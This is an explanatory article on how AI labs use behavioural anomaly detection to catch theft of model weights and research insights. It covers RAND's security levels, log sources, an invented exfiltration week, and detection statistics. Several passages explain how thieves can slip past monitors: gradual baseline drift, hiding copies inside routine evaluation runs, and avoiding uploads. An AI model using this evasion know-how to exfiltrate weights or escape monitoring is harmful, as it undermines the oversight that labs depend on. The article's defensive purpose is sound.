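# Detecting unusual user behaviour around proprietary AI models

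## What is behaviour-based threat detection, and why would an AI lab use it?

Behaviour-based threat detection is a family of computer-security methods that look for attackers by what they do on a system. Software records the activity of people and machines, builds a statistical baseline of what is ordinary for each, and flags departures from it. Vendors sell this software as user and entity behaviour analytics (UEBA), where "entities" are servers, applications and other machines. The method suits organisations that have to keep their most valuable files open to many staff. AI labs are in this position because their researchers, engineers and contractors, and increasingly their software agents, work every day with the files a thief would most want.

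### What there is to steal

The best-known target is the model weights, the learned numbers that make a model work. RAND, an American research organisation, devoted its report *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) to them because they embody all the data, algorithms and computing power that went into training. The computing power reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who copies the weights avoids the expense of reproducing them and needs only the model's architecture, the structure into which the numbers fit, and enough computing power to run the model. RAND estimated the cost of running it at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). A thief may be able to infer the architecture from the weights.

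The thief also escapes most of the developer's safeguards. Normally, a customer's request goes to the developer's servers, where separate software can screen it for dangerous questions and the developer can withhold an answer or suspend the account. These controls don't apply when someone runs the stolen weights on other hardware, and nobody at the lab sees the requests. The model's trained tendency to refuse certain requests is stored in the weights, but the thief can remove it by training the model further (fine-tuning), and the developer cannot recall the stolen file.

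RAND set the other assets aside, partly because they are harder to guard. The architecture is small enough for an engineer to memorise, and more people need to know it. Developers often scrape training data from public sources or buy it from commercial suppliers, so they have less exclusive control over it.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), from the same organisation, defines an algorithmic insight as a technique, method or design know-how that materially improves AI systems, such as a better architecture, a better training method or a cheaper way to run the finished model. Between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the computing power needed for a fixed level of language-model performance about every eight months. A stolen insight is not a working model, and it is little use to someone without the computing power, data and engineers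 to apply it. But a well-equipped rival can use it in every model it builds afterwards. The same insight may exist at once in a code repository, a design document and a researcher's head.

Behavioural monitoring has much more to detect when someone steals a model's weights than when someone leaks an insight. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, which RAND considers an advantage for defenders because copying that much data is easier to notice or prevent. An insight can fit in a chat message, and participants in a workshop held by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought some of the most important insights could leak through an overheard phone call.

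### Insiders and borrowed accounts

An insider is a person with authorised access, such as an employee, a contractor or a member of a supplier's staff. A malicious insider uses that access to steal. They may want money or have a grievance, or they may be acting under pressure from someone else. RAND lists bribery, extortion and placing a candidate in a job among the ways to get model weights.

Careless insiders can put secrets at risk without meaning harm. A researcher might copy weights to a less secure server because the work goes faster there, leave a password in published code, or explain an unpublished method to a stranger at a conference. Experts at a May 2025 workshop run by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues saw leaks through conversation as a major risk. They consistently ranked human-intelligence threats, which include careless talk as well as spying, highest.

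An outsider can also get in through someone else's account, by tricking an employee into giving up a password, finding one that a developer has exposed, or taking over a work laptop. Security people call such an account compromised. The breach of the US Office of Personnel Management, the federal government's human-resources agency, began with credentials stolen from a subcontractor.

Access control, the system of permissions that determines who may open which file, stops none of these people once the account in use has permission, because it doesn't check why they want the file or where they will send a copy. A lab can still do a lot by narrowing what permission allows. At the third of its five security levels, RAND recommends that researchers work with the weights only through software that makes copying them difficult, and that no more than 20 people be allowed to make full copies. But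 many workflows, including popular tools for debugging and for studying a model's inner workings, give their users full access to the weights. As long as a lab depends on such tools, some of its people can copy the weights, so it has to monitor how they use that access.

### Fixed rules and baselines

Much intrusion detection relies on signatures, which are stored patterns of known attacks, such as a sequence of bytes from a piece of malware. Labs can also use fixed rules, such as forbidding uploads to personal storage sites or raising an alert whenever anyone copies more than 50 gigabytes in a day. Rules are easy to explain and check, and an analyst can usually see at once why one was triggered. But signatures and rules both miss attacks that don't match them. For example, a thief on a stolen account may use only the approved tools that the account's owner uses, leaving no malware to find.

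A baseline compares each person's activity with their own history instead of applying one threshold to everyone. Suppose an engineer routinely moves 200 gigabytes a day between training servers, while a recruiter moves almost nothing. A rule that flags anyone who moves more than 50 gigabytes would flag the engineer every working day but miss someone using the recruiter's account to copy 20 gigabytes of code. A baseline would catch that copy without flagging the engineer's routine transfers.

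Microsoft's *What is user and entity behavior analytics (UEBA)?* describes how this software usually works. It collects sign-ins, locations, data access and logs from servers and network devices, and uses them to build and keep updating a profile of every user and machine. It can also compare each one with its peers and with the whole organisation. A large departure, such as an abnormally big data transfer, sends an alert to the security team. Microsoft sells UEBA software, so its account is better evidence of how the method works than of how effective it is. Microsoft acknowledges that an anomaly on its own does not show malice, and that several anomalies along the successive stages of an attack are a stronger sign.

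A baseline is useful because it can catch an attack nobody has seen before. For the same reason, it may flag legitimate activity that is new, as LIMSWiki's *Intrusion detection system* points out. InformIT's *Intrusion Detection Overview* warns that the approach can produce a large number of false alarms. This is awkward for a research organisation, where people routinely start new projects, join new teams and run unusually large jobs. A baseline may also miss an insider who steals valuable files if copying them is already part of that person's ordinary work.

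For these reasons the two approaches complement each other, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend using baselines in addition to rules and signatures. Some rules need no record of past behaviour. For example, RAND's list includes honeypots, such as a fake copy of the weights on a poorly protected server that no employee has access to. Any attempt to open the copy is suspicious, whoever makes it. However, many of the experts RAND consulted thought honeypots were ineffective.

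### Alerts, identity checks and blocks

The lab decides separately what happens when behaviour is flagged. An alert notifies a security analyst, who looks at the context and decides whether to investigate. Until the analyst acts, the account keeps working and any copying continues.

An extra identity check requires users to prove who they are again, typically by touching a hardware security key. RAND includes this as a routine measure from its second security level upwards, either for every sensitive interaction or for any that occurs more than a short time (60 seconds, for example) after the last check. The check can shut out someone who has only a stolen password, but a malicious insider will pass it because their key and identity are genuine.

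An automatic block cuts the connection or suspends the account without waiting for a person to act. It can stop an insider's copying within seconds, but it does the most damage when the detector is wrong. It may kill a training run or lock a researcher out just before a deadline. A lab can also cap how fast data may leave its network (an egress limit), which applies whether or not a detector has flagged anything.

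### Counting the mistakes

InformIT distinguishes false positives, which are alarms over legitimate activity, from false negatives, which are malicious activity that the system fails to detect. A lab can use three ratios to compare these errors. In a hypothetical example, a lab examines 10,000 user-days (one user-day is one person's activity on one day), and ten of them contain part of a theft.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
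|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Harmless | 100 | 9,890 | 9,990 |
| Total | 108 | 9,892 | 10,000 |

The false positive rate is the share of harmless user-days that the detector flags, here 100 out of 9,990, or about 1 per cent. Recall is the share of real attacks that it flags, here 8 out of 10, or 80 per cent. Precision is the share of flags that are real attacks, here 8 out of 108, or about 7 per cent.

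A vendor could truthfully say that this detector wrongly flags only one harmless day in a hundred. Roughly thirteen of every fourteen alerts would still be false alarms, because harmless days vastly outnumber harmful ones. Precision is also easier to measure than recall. Analysts learn which alerts were real as they investigate them, but nobody knows how many thefts went unflagged. To estimate recall, a lab has to stage attacks on itself or look back at thefts discovered in some other way.

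### How much monitoring, against whom

The two RAND studies match defences to attackers. The 2024 report identifies 38 attack vectors, meaning ways of getting closer to the weights, in nine categories that range from software flaws to armed break-ins. It sorts attackers into five numbered classes by their resources. The lowest class is roughly one person with a few days and $1,000, and the highest is about 1,000 specialists with years to work, up to $1 billion and the backing of a state. The report puts insiders in the third class with criminal hacking groups because it judges that robust defence against either costs about the same. Each of the five security levels is a set of measures that experts judged sufficient against the attacker class with the same number, or plausibly sufficient at the highest level.

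The study of insights, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published on 20 July 2026, keeps this structure and lists 44 vectors. Most come from the earlier report, but six are new, including shoulder surfing and elicitation, which means drawing information out of someone in conversation. The levels for insights add to the levels for weights, and within each framework a higher level includes everything below it. The table lists the main additions on monitoring and personnel.

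| Level and attacker | Weights (2024) | Insights (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| 1: amateurs | Log of which account accessed the weights, and when | Intrusion detection by signature and by anomaly on networks and machines |
| 2: professional opportunists | Uneditable record of all sensitive interactions; control of stray copies | Exit procedures for leavers; security training; protection for whistleblowers |
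| 3: criminal groups and insiders | Automated anomaly detection; manual review of samples; insider threat programme | UEBA; tools that block suspect data transfers; screening of new hires; spot checks |
| 4: leading state hackers | Alerts on anything outside known patterns; two-tier insider programme | Surveillance that combines building entry, travel, meetings and communications |
| 5: top-priority state operations | No one works with the system alone | Government-style clearance for some insights; no remote work on them |

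For weights, automated anomaly detection begins at level 3. A level 2 lab keeps records but does not search them automatically for anomalies, and its threat model leaves out insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks at that level. At level 3 the lab looks for jumps in the volume of data, unusually long connections and a surge in the number of connections. When it monitors queries to the model, it adds up each user's activity across sessions to catch theft spread over many small ones. The insider threat programme relies heavily on people. It includes background checks for all employees, repeat screening every six months for those with access to the weights, and training in how to report a worrying colleague. RAND supports this training with a US Department of Defense finding that someone had noticed concerning behaviour before the arrest in almost 40 per cent of cases that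 ended in an employee's conviction for taking data out.

At Level 4, the lab defines a small set of well-understood uses, and any communication that fits none of them raises an alert. Staff then either add the new use to the set or treat it as a breach. This is far stricter than flagging events that look rare, and RAND accepts that a lab may not manage it for all of its systems. Level 4 also divides the insider programme into two tiers. A general tier covers everyone with access to internal resources, while people with direct access to the weights come under a regime modelled on the US military's for staff who handle nuclear weapons.

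The insights framework introduces anomaly detection at level 1, but only for networks and machines. Level 3 adds baselines for individual people, because one knowledgeable employee can be enough for a theft. The baselines also cover service accounts, which programs use instead of people. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose that the software raise an alert when someone finds a new path into a restricted set of insights, when data access spikes, or when an administrator behaves unusually. By level 4, the monitoring also covers where staff travel, whom they meet and what they write.

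Both frameworks rest on expert judgement and past attacks elsewhere. Neither team measured how often monitoring catches a thief. Each level also combines several security measures, so its claimed protection cannot be credited to anomaly detection alone. The 2024 report's experts largely agreed about levels 1 and 2 but disagreed more about the higher levels. Some believed that level 3 would be enough against every attacker, while others believed that no system would seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

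There was broad agreement that insiders and human intelligence gathering are primary risks to insights, and that technical controls alone cannot deal with them. For example, a conversation at a party leaves no log for a detector to score. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore build their framework around compartmentalisation, which means dividing knowledge so that no single person holds all of it, and use behavioural monitoring to watch the boundaries between compartments.

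## Which records show how people use a model, its code and its data?

To monitor the boundaries between compartments, a lab needs records of who crosses them. Sign-in systems, storage servers, code hosts and chat tools already record each use in a log. Labs keep most of these logs for other reasons, such as tracing faults or sharing out computing time. The logs show which account did something and when, but seldom why, so theft and ordinary work often look the same in them.

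### What the logs contain

The table gives the typical contents of one record from each source, though the exact fields vary between products. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights that a training program saves at intervals so that training can resume after a crash. A job scheduler queues training and evaluation runs and assigns them to machines. A repository stores code and the history of its changes.

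| Source | What one record contains | What would look suspicious | Ordinary work that looks the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-ins | Account, time, device, network address, type of identity check, success or failure | A new device in a new country; many failures, then a success | Conference travel; a replacement laptop; a private network that hides the user's location |
| Weight storage | Account, file, operation (read, write, delete), bytes, requesting machine | A full read of a model by an account that has never opened it | Copying checkpoints to another cluster; loading a model for evaluation |
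| Job scheduler | Account, project, program, machines, start and finish times | A small job with a vague name that reads weights and writes them elsewhere | Debugging; test runs at night, when machines are free |
| Code repositories | Account, repository, operation (copy, change, download), time | Copies of many repositories within an hour | The first week on a new team; a clean-up across projects |
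| Datasets | Account, dataset, query or file, amount of data | Export of a whole dataset by someone who usually takes samples | Rebuilding a training set; searching for duplicates |
| Documents and chat | Account, document or channel, operation, changes to sharing | Hundreds of old design notes opened in a day; a file shared with a personal address | Joining a project; writing a survey of past results before a deadline |
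| Internal AI assistants | Account, question, documents retrieved, answer | Questions about where another team keeps its weights | A new colleague asking the same questions |
| Outbound network traffic | Source machine, destination, time, duration, bytes | A large or steady flow to a destination new to the lab | Backups; publishing an open model; sending data to a university partner |

The largest reads in these logs are often routine. For example, if a team evaluates a 2-terabyte model by running 40 copies at once, and each copy loads the weights from central storage, the log will record 80 terabytes of reads in a morning. A thief needs only one copy, which would add 2 terabytes to that total. Records of where the data goes next are more useful, because an evaluation run has no need to send weights outside the lab's network.

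Every source also misses some activity. Programmers who use Git, the most common system for managing code, normally begin by copying a whole repository to their own machine. The server logs the copy but not what they then read there. Records of outbound traffic show how much data went where, but not what the data was if the sender encrypted it.

A sign-in record shows that someone presented the right credentials, but not who they were. RAND's 2024 report cites the breach of the password manager LastPass, in which attackers installed software that captured an employee's keystrokes on a home computer and then used the employee's password. Attackers can also get in without signing in. In an attack on the email service Outlook, hackers obtained a cryptographic key and used it to forge the digital passes that a system normally issues after a sign-in, which let them enter accounts at dozens of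 organisations. A lab can look for such forgeries by checking that every session traces back to a recorded sign-in.

Records from AI assistants are unusual because they contain the user's question in plain words. In October 2026, the US Justice Department announced the arrest of an OpenAI engineer on a charge of hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. According to Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026), a court filing alleges that he used the company's internal AI tool to find documents about executives visiting Saudi Arabia, and to find out which OpenAI officials were most likely to attend meetings with Saudi ministers. Someone arranging those trips might have asked the same questions, so they look odd mainly because an engineer asked them.

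A lab learns more from these logs when it links them. Training jobs often run under shared service accounts, so the storage log may show only that a service account opened a checkpoint. The scheduler's log shows who submitted the job, and the network log shows where the machine then sent data. To link them, the lab needs synchronized clocks and consistent names across its systems. It also has to protect the logs from its own administrators, since an administrator who stole weights could otherwise delete the evidence. At security level 4, RAND adds hardware protection for monitoring logs, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose writing security logs to media that nobody can overwrite.

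### One researcher's week

Dana, an invented researcher in San Francisco, works on evaluation, the testing of newly trained models. In a normal week she signs in from a company laptop during the day, launches a few jobs and sends almost nothing outside the network.

On Monday morning a researcher starts an evaluation run that reads 80 terabytes of weights, the largest read from her account all week. The run deserves no attention because her team's new checkpoint appeared the night before, three colleagues have started similar runs, and the data stays on the lab's own machines.

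On Tuesday, an employee works until two in the morning to meet a Wednesday conference deadline, and half her team is online as well. The same day, her account copies a repository she has never used and opens 150 documents belonging to another group. She joins that group next week, and her new manager has approved the access. An analyst who can see the transfer record can close the case in a minute, but without it her activity looks like the most alarming event of the week so far.

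At 3:10 on Wednesday morning, an hour after Dana stopped work, her account signs in from an unfamiliar computer through a hosting company in another country. The password and the code from her phone are both correct. She may be using a new laptop and a VPN that hides her location. Ten minutes later, the account asks the internal AI assistant where the lab keeps the final checkpoint of an unreleased model, which people who are changing teams often ask too.

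Shortly before 3 a.m. on Thursday, the account starts a two-hour job named "test" on a single machine. The job reads that checkpoint, which neither Dana's old team nor her new one uses, and writes it to a temporary folder. It moves a fortieth as much data as Monday's run.

Early on Friday, the same machine starts sending data to a cloud storage account that nobody at the lab has used before. By 4 a.m., it has sent 40 gigabytes. Researchers sometimes send files to university collaborators this way.

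The activity on Monday and Tuesday, the busiest days, is harmless. The four night-time events are small, and each has an ordinary explanation, but taken in order they amount to getting in, finding the file, collecting it and starting to send it out. Microsoft regards a pattern that follows successive stages of an attack as a stronger sign than any single anomaly.

A combination of unusual events is much stronger evidence than any one of them. Suppose that in any week, in a lab of 1,000 people, 50 sign in from a new machine, 20 ask where another team keeps its checkpoints, 20 run a job on a checkpoint outside their own projects, and 10 upload to a new outside destination. If the lab investigated each event separately, it would open about 100 cases a week, nearly all of them innocent. If the events were unrelated, someone in the lab would do all four in the same week about once in 5,000 weeks,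 or almost a century.

The two events are related, though, because people often ask where a checkpoint is when they are about to use it. If half of those who ask go on to run such a job, the two coincide about once in 200 weeks, or roughly every four years, rather than once a century. That is still rare enough to justify waking an analyst.

So an analyst has to look for a single innocent cause that could produce several of the signals. Dana's change of team might explain the question to the assistant, and perhaps the job, but not the foreign computer or the upload. Scoring software automates this kind of weighing, with varying success.

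Records that contradict each other can reveal a misused account faster. If Dana's badge opens the office door while her account has an active session abroad, someone else is probably using the account. But people can fake badge records too. According to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint, Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer whom a jury convicted of stealing information about the company's AI chips, appeared to be in the United States during months he spent in China because another employee was using his badge to enter the office. Comparing his badge records with the locations of his sign-ins might have exposed this, provided that he was signing in from China and not disguising his location.

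If Dana herself were the thief, she would use her own laptop at her usual hours and would already know where her team keeps its checkpoints. She could make her copy during Monday's evaluation run. Only the upload would stand out, and she could avoid that by carrying the file out on a portable drive. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would prohibit such drives at level 3 on any system that touches sensitive insights, with tightly controlled exceptions.

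### When everyone may read everything

Thursday's job looked odd because neither of Dana's teams used the checkpoint. The lab can only notice this if different teams use different things. Where anyone may open any project, people browse for ideas, borrow code and look around out of curiosity. If 600 people open a project's files over a few months, one more reader isn't unusual. If only 15 people have permission, the lab needs no statistics to notice a sixteenth person trying to open them.

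Open access also removes two kinds of record that could help expose a thief. When permissions are narrow, the log shows refused attempts to open a folder. Employees who need access have to request it, and the request shows their reason and who approved it.

OpenAI's code is the best-documented example of the problem. In the November 2026 Reuters story, as NDTV published it, five people familiar with the company's practices said that a single repository, or monorepo, held most of its code. Anyone with access to the code could see the details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The five also said that OpenAI had kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack. OpenAI and one of the five told Reuters that the company has since restricted access to sensitive work.

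OpenAI replied that much of its most sensitive work sits in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the monorepo doesn't contain all of its code or critical details of its models, including the weights. Both accounts can be true, because some of the most sensitive work may still be in the monorepo, and a repository without weights can hold many projects that a competitor would like to read. Outsiders can't check either account. The claims OpenAI was answering come from unnamed people, some of whom had long been worried about security, and the reply comes from a company defending its record.

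The sources complained about access, but the arrangement also weakens detection. The permissions allow an engineer to read an unrelated project in a shared repository, and colleagues may do so every day. If staff copy the whole repository, the server logs the same entry whether someone wants one folder or everything. Some large repositories let users fetch only the parts they need, which gives a more useful record.

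Reuters suggests that the monorepo's size and complexity may once have deterred some attackers, but that this protection has weakened now that AI agents can sift through that much material. *Monorepos make coding agents more useful* (Plumb, 2026) describes how researchers at the security company Hacktron got from a bug in OpenAI's community forum to the monorepo in less than 72 hours, through employees' ChatGPT accounts and a coding tool that one employee had connected to the monorepo. They proposed one harmless change and stopped without reading the source code. A thief in the same position would have been using an employee's identity in a repository where employees read widely.

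Misuse is also hard to detect from chat records. OpenAI said that the outside hacker who took details of GPT-4 in 2023 had reached only Slack channels available to all staff. Every employee has a normal reason to read such channels, so a record of an account reading them is weak evidence of misuse.

Labs have reasons to accept this. A single repository makes it easier to work across a codebase, as Plumb notes, and Reuters reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to keep an open research culture because it attracts staff and helps ideas develop. Google seems to be moving toward tighter access. Heather Adkins, its vice president of security engineering, told the Wall Street Journal, "Those open environments will become more constrained." Google can already restrict certain computers to certain purposes, and it can make engineers do their most sensitive work in rooms where outside phones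 and computers aren't allowed. These controls make theft harder and activity more predictable, because a computer with one purpose has a much narrower baseline of normal activity than a general-purpose laptop.

### Fewer copies and fewer readers

A lab has more control over its weights than over its know-how because it can decide where the files are kept, but copies multiply unless it limits them. RAND considers five settings in which weights need protection: training, research, the company's own use of the model, the service it sells to the public, and machines that another organisation runs on its own premises. Researchers may make further copies for debugging. Each copy has its own log, or none. RAND warns that someone can still steal the weights, despite otherwise comprehensive security, if less secure copies exist elsewhere.

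Under RAND's benchmark, weights are kept on servers and off local devices such as laptops from level 2 upwards. RAND says that gathering all copies into a limited number of access-controlled, monitored systems is a prerequisite for many other forms of security and control. This helps detection because a few logs then cover every legitimate read. A weights file found anywhere else is suspicious, even if the lab knows nothing about who put it there.

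Reducing the number of people who can read the weights also helps. If 400 people each open them three times, the log gains 1,200 entries a week and analysts can check only a sample. With 15 people it gains 45, few enough to ask about every one. RAND's experts particularly disagreed about how far to go. Some insisted that the weights cannot be secure unless the number of authorised people falls sharply, for example to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, unfeasible or unjustified.

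Part of that dispute goes away if researchers work through the copy-resistant software that RAND recommends at level 3. RAND notes that most uses do not require flexible access to the full weights. If a service loads the weights, runs the model and returns only the results, the storage log should show almost no other readers, so a person who opens the files directly stands out however little they take. Some researchers' tools will still need the full weights, but they are a small group and can be watched closely.

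Labs also need to monitor the people who maintain the service. Experts told RAND that even systems with several layers of defence may give certain individuals emergency access to everything, including all the encryption keys. These people may work in operations or legal departments, some of which are not technically adept and so are more vulnerable to attack. Emergency access bypasses many other defences. It should be rare, so if the lab logs it reliably, each use is easy to spot and check against a known emergency.

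When a second person must approve access to model weights, each recorded read has a matching approval, and a colleague can say what the access was for. Storage logs alone don't provide this. A read without an approval means that the controls have failed or that someone has bypassed them. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, lists this two-party authorisation among more than 100 security controls.

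Brass-Gershovich and colleagues try to get some of the same clarity for know-how by dividing it into compartments. A lab might separate its new model architectures from its methods for processing training data, or its research prototypes from its production systems. At level 3, the logs tag every read, write and export that crosses a boundary between compartments, and repeated copying from several compartments into one destination must trigger an alert. Administrators receive extra privileges only for a limited time and a stated task, such as a numbered repair request, so an analyst can compare what they did with that task.

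Compartments lose their value for detection if their permissions are out of date. A researcher who changes teams three times and keeps every old permission can read four teams' work without crossing any boundary the software recognises. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore want each compartment's authorisation list regularly checked against the access people really have. They also warn that coding assistants and other internal AI tools with broad access may show restricted material to people without permission to see it. If such a tool reads every compartment under its own account, the logs record the tool but not the person using it. The lab has to attach the user's identity to each document request the tool makes and check that user's permissions for the document.

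## How does a detector decide that activity is unusual?

Much of the software that searches logs for odd behaviour still follows a design that Dorothy Denning, an American computer scientist, published in 1987. Her model works on audit records, each of which contains a subject (a person or program), an action, an object such as a file, and a time. It uses these records to build profiles, which are baselines for one kind of activity, such as how many files an account reads in a day. It compares each new record with the relevant profile, reports an anomaly if the two don't fit, and updates the profile as habits change. A separate set of rules catches known kinds of misuse.

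This design does not depend on a particular computer, security flaw or type of attack, so later systems could keep it and change the parts. Jackson, Stallings and colleagues designed an early one, called NADIR, for the computer network of Los Alamos National Laboratory, where security auditors traditionally reviewed the records by hand. Each week, NADIR summarised the activity of each user and of the whole network, and compared the summaries with experts' rules about suspicious behaviour and normal use. Newer methods rely less on written rules and more on statistics, and differ mainly in what they compare a person's activity with.

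### Thresholds and a person's own past

A single limit on volume rarely suits everybody, so a detector can instead measure how far today's count lies from the account's own average.

Suppose an engineer reads 40 files on an average day, with a standard deviation of 15. The standard deviation measures how far a typical day strays from the average, so on most days this engineer reads between 25 and 55 files. One Thursday the account reads 400. Subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation gives the z-score:

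(400 − 40) / 15 = 24

A common threshold for an alert is 3. Daily file counts don't follow a bell curve, because they include many quiet days and a few enormous ones, when someone reorganises a folder or runs a program that opens everything in it. If they did, the engineer would go above 3 on about one day in 740 and would practically never reach 24. Chebyshev's inequality, which holds whatever the distribution, guarantees only that at most one day in 576 is 24 or more standard deviations from the average (576 is 24 squared). In a lab of 1,000 people, that would allow one or two such counts a day.

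A detector can avoid assuming a bell curve by ranking the day among the account's own past days. If the engineer's busiest day in the past year came to 120 files, a day with 400 ranks first. So does a day with 121, because the ranking doesn't reflect the size of the jump. The advantage is that a few extreme days in the history can't distort the scale.

The profile also has to be updated as the person's behaviour changes, and a patient thief can exploit that. Young, Memory and colleagues, in *Detecting Unknown Insider Threat Scenarios*, point out that insiders who take up malicious activity gradually can create a baseline against which it looks normal. Suppose the detector compares each day with the previous four weeks, and a thief reads 5 per cent more files every week. After a year the account reads about 500 files a day instead of 40. If the day-to-day variation grows in proportion, the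 z-score stays at about a third throughout. Adding a second baseline from a year earlier would reveal the increase, but it would also flag everyone whose job has changed since.

### Comparison with colleagues

Suppose the engineer's team spent that week moving its projects to new storage, and its members averaged 350 files a day with a standard deviation of 100. Against the team, the engineer's z-score is (400 − 350) / 100 = 0.5, which is not unusual. Both scores are correct, because the 24 measures how much the engineer has changed and the 0.5 measures how much the engineer differed from colleagues that week.

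The lab has to decide how to combine the two scores. If an alert requires both to be high, the migration sets off no alerts, but a thief on the team, or an outsider with a team member's password, can also copy 400 files of their choosing without setting one off while the migration lasts. If one high score is enough, the whole team sets off alerts every day until the migration ends. Neither score shows whether the 400 files belonged to the migration, but an analyst could check that in the project's records.

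A newcomer has no history, so the peer group is the only baseline available, and the lab has to decide who is in it. The staff directory lists official teams, but these lag behind the way people work. *Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity*, by Senator, Goldberg and colleagues, also derived groups from the logs, by linking people who emailed one another or shared printers and computers and using an algorithm to find clusters. These groups follow reorganisations more closely, but a thief who spends long enough in another team's folders could be grouped with that team.

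Senator and colleagues compared each day's activity with the whole company's, with that of the person's group, and with the person's own other days. Comparing with the person's own days gave the best results, but the test may have favoured this method because another team had added simulated attacks to real employees' logs. An attack day therefore contained everything the employee normally did plus something extra, whereas a real thief might do less ordinary work that day.

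### Many measures at once

A thief's activity may look normal on every individual measure. Reading 60 files, sending out 2 gigabytes, opening a third project and working until nine in the evening are each ordinary, but few people do all four on the same day. An isolation forest is a method for finding such rare combinations.

The algorithm takes a sample of user-days, each described by several measures. It picks a measure at random, say files read, and cuts the sample in two at a random value. It then cuts each part again, on another random measure, and continues until every user-day is alone. A day that resembles many others takes many cuts to separate, while an odd one drops out after a few. The algorithm repeats this with a hundred or more random trees and averages the number of cuts, h. The score is

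score = 2^(−h / c)

where c is the average number of cuts one would expect for a sample of that size, about 10.25 for 256 user-days. A day that takes 12 cuts scores 0.44, and a day that takes only 4 scores 0.76. The algorithm needs no examples of theft. But the one employee who runs the backups will be alone in the data every night, so the lab does better to feed it measures that each person's own history has already put in proportion.

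Another method finds odd combinations by training a classifier. Senator and colleagues made artificial user-days by drawing each measure separately from its real values, which destroyed any relationship between the measures. They then trained a classifier to tell real days from artificial ones. A real day that resembles the artificial ones has an unusual combination of values. They judged the results by AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen attack day ranks above a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The method reached 0.970 with all 83 measures. It fell to 0.793 after they removed 29 measures that varied little from day to day, which shows that measures that look useless alone can help a great deal in combination.

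### Whether something happened, and how much

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input into a short code and then rebuilds the input from that code. Engineers train it only on ordinary activity, so it learns to rebuild ordinary days well. It makes large errors when it rebuilds a day unlike those, and the size of the error is the anomaly score.

*Mask-Based Window-Level Insider Threat Detection for Campaign Discovery* (Cain and Beadles, 2026) examines why such networks often do badly on office logs. It divides each person's activity into 24-hour windows and represents each window as a grid of 24 hours by 12 measures, such as sign-ins, file copies and the use of portable drives. Most of the 288 cells are empty, because people sleep and rarely do everything at once, so a standard autoencoder learns mostly to rebuild the empty cells. Cain and Beadles therefore split the grid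 in two. A "mask" records whether anything happened in each cell, and a separate grid records how much. The network gets a penalty for wrong amounts only in cells where something happened.

The 3:10 a.m. sign-in to Dana's account in the previous section is only one event, a very small number compared with a normal day's activity, but it changes a cell in the mask from empty to full.

They tested the idea on r4.2, a release of simulated office logs from CERT, the security division of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. They measured success by PR-AUC, the area under the precision–recall curve, which is roughly a detector's average precision as its threshold is lowered to catch more of the attacks. A perfect detector scores 1, while a random ranking scores the share of windows that are malicious, which is usually close to zero.

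| What the network rebuilds | Window | PR-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Amounts only (standard autoencoder) | 24 hours | 0.234 |
| Mask only | 24 hours | 0.714 |
| Mask and amounts | 24 hours | 0.716 |
| Mask only | 12 hours | 0.277 |
| Mask only | 48 hours | 0.682 |

The mask tripled the score, and adding the amounts back made almost no difference. The window's length mattered nearly as much as the mask. Cain and Beadles suggest that a 12-hour window gives too little context to tell an attack from ordinary variation, while a 48-hour window dilutes the attack.

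The mask changes when an account reads a checkpoint for the first time. If Dana herself copied weights during Monday's evaluation run, however, hardly any new cells would fill, because her team already reads weights at that hour.

### Who opens what

The methods so far mostly count activity without accounting for which files someone opened. A model of who accesses what treats the logs as a network that links people to the repositories, datasets and documents they use. It estimates how likely a new link is from the existing links.

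Suppose 14 people have opened a design folder this quarter, and any two of them share, on average, 60 per cent of their other folders. A fifteenth person who shares half of their folders with this group is probably joining the work. Someone who shares 1 per cent stands out after opening a single document. This comparison helps to protect research ideas, because a thief may need only one document, which a volume measure would miss. It works poorly for people whose jobs span every group, such as security staff, and for shared repositories that everyone reads. Google's Facade, covered in the next section, trains a model of this kind by contrasting real accesses with made-up ones.

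Uppuluri, Noushad and Kumar (2026), in *A Consensus-Bayesian Framework for Detecting Malicious Activity in Enterprise Directory Access Graphs*, borrow their version from the mathematics of how opinions spread. They treat people who use the same directories as a group whose members influence one another and, in ordinary conditions, settle into a stable pattern. When a member starts to act independently, or reaches into another group's directories, the variation within the group grows. The detector converts the growth into a number L between 0 and 1 and uses it to update p, the estimated probability that something is wrong:

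new p = L·p / (L·p + (1 − L)(1 − p))

If p starts at 1 per cent and L is 0.9 for three periods in a row, p rises to 8, then 45, then 88 per cent. Because each period's p is used to calculate the next, several moderate signals can add up to a strong one. But if variation doesn't grow in some period, L is 0, so p falls to 0 and can never rise again. Software that uses the formula would therefore need a minimum value for p. Uppuluri and colleagues tested the method only on simulated accesses, and nobody can yet tell how often the groups in a real company are stable enough for it.

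### One day or a whole campaign

Most of these detectors score one window of activity at a time, usually a day. A theft may take weeks, and security researchers call the whole sequence a campaign. To find a campaign, a detector has to combine the scores of many windows, and the way it combines them affects which thefts it catches.

If a thief uses the account of the engineer who reads 40 files a day and reads 25 extra files each day, the daily z-score is (65 − 40) / 15 = 1.7, well under the threshold of 3. Over 20 working days, the extra files total 500. If the days vary independently, the standard deviation of a 20-day total is 15 × √20, or about 67, so the z-score for the month is 500 / 67, or about 7.5. Monthly totals therefore make slow theft easier to detect, but they make sudden theft less obvious. Taking 360 extra files in a single night gives a z-score of 24 for that day but only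 5.4 for the month. Busy days also tend to come in runs, which makes monthly totals vary more than this calculation assumes and lowers both monthly scores.

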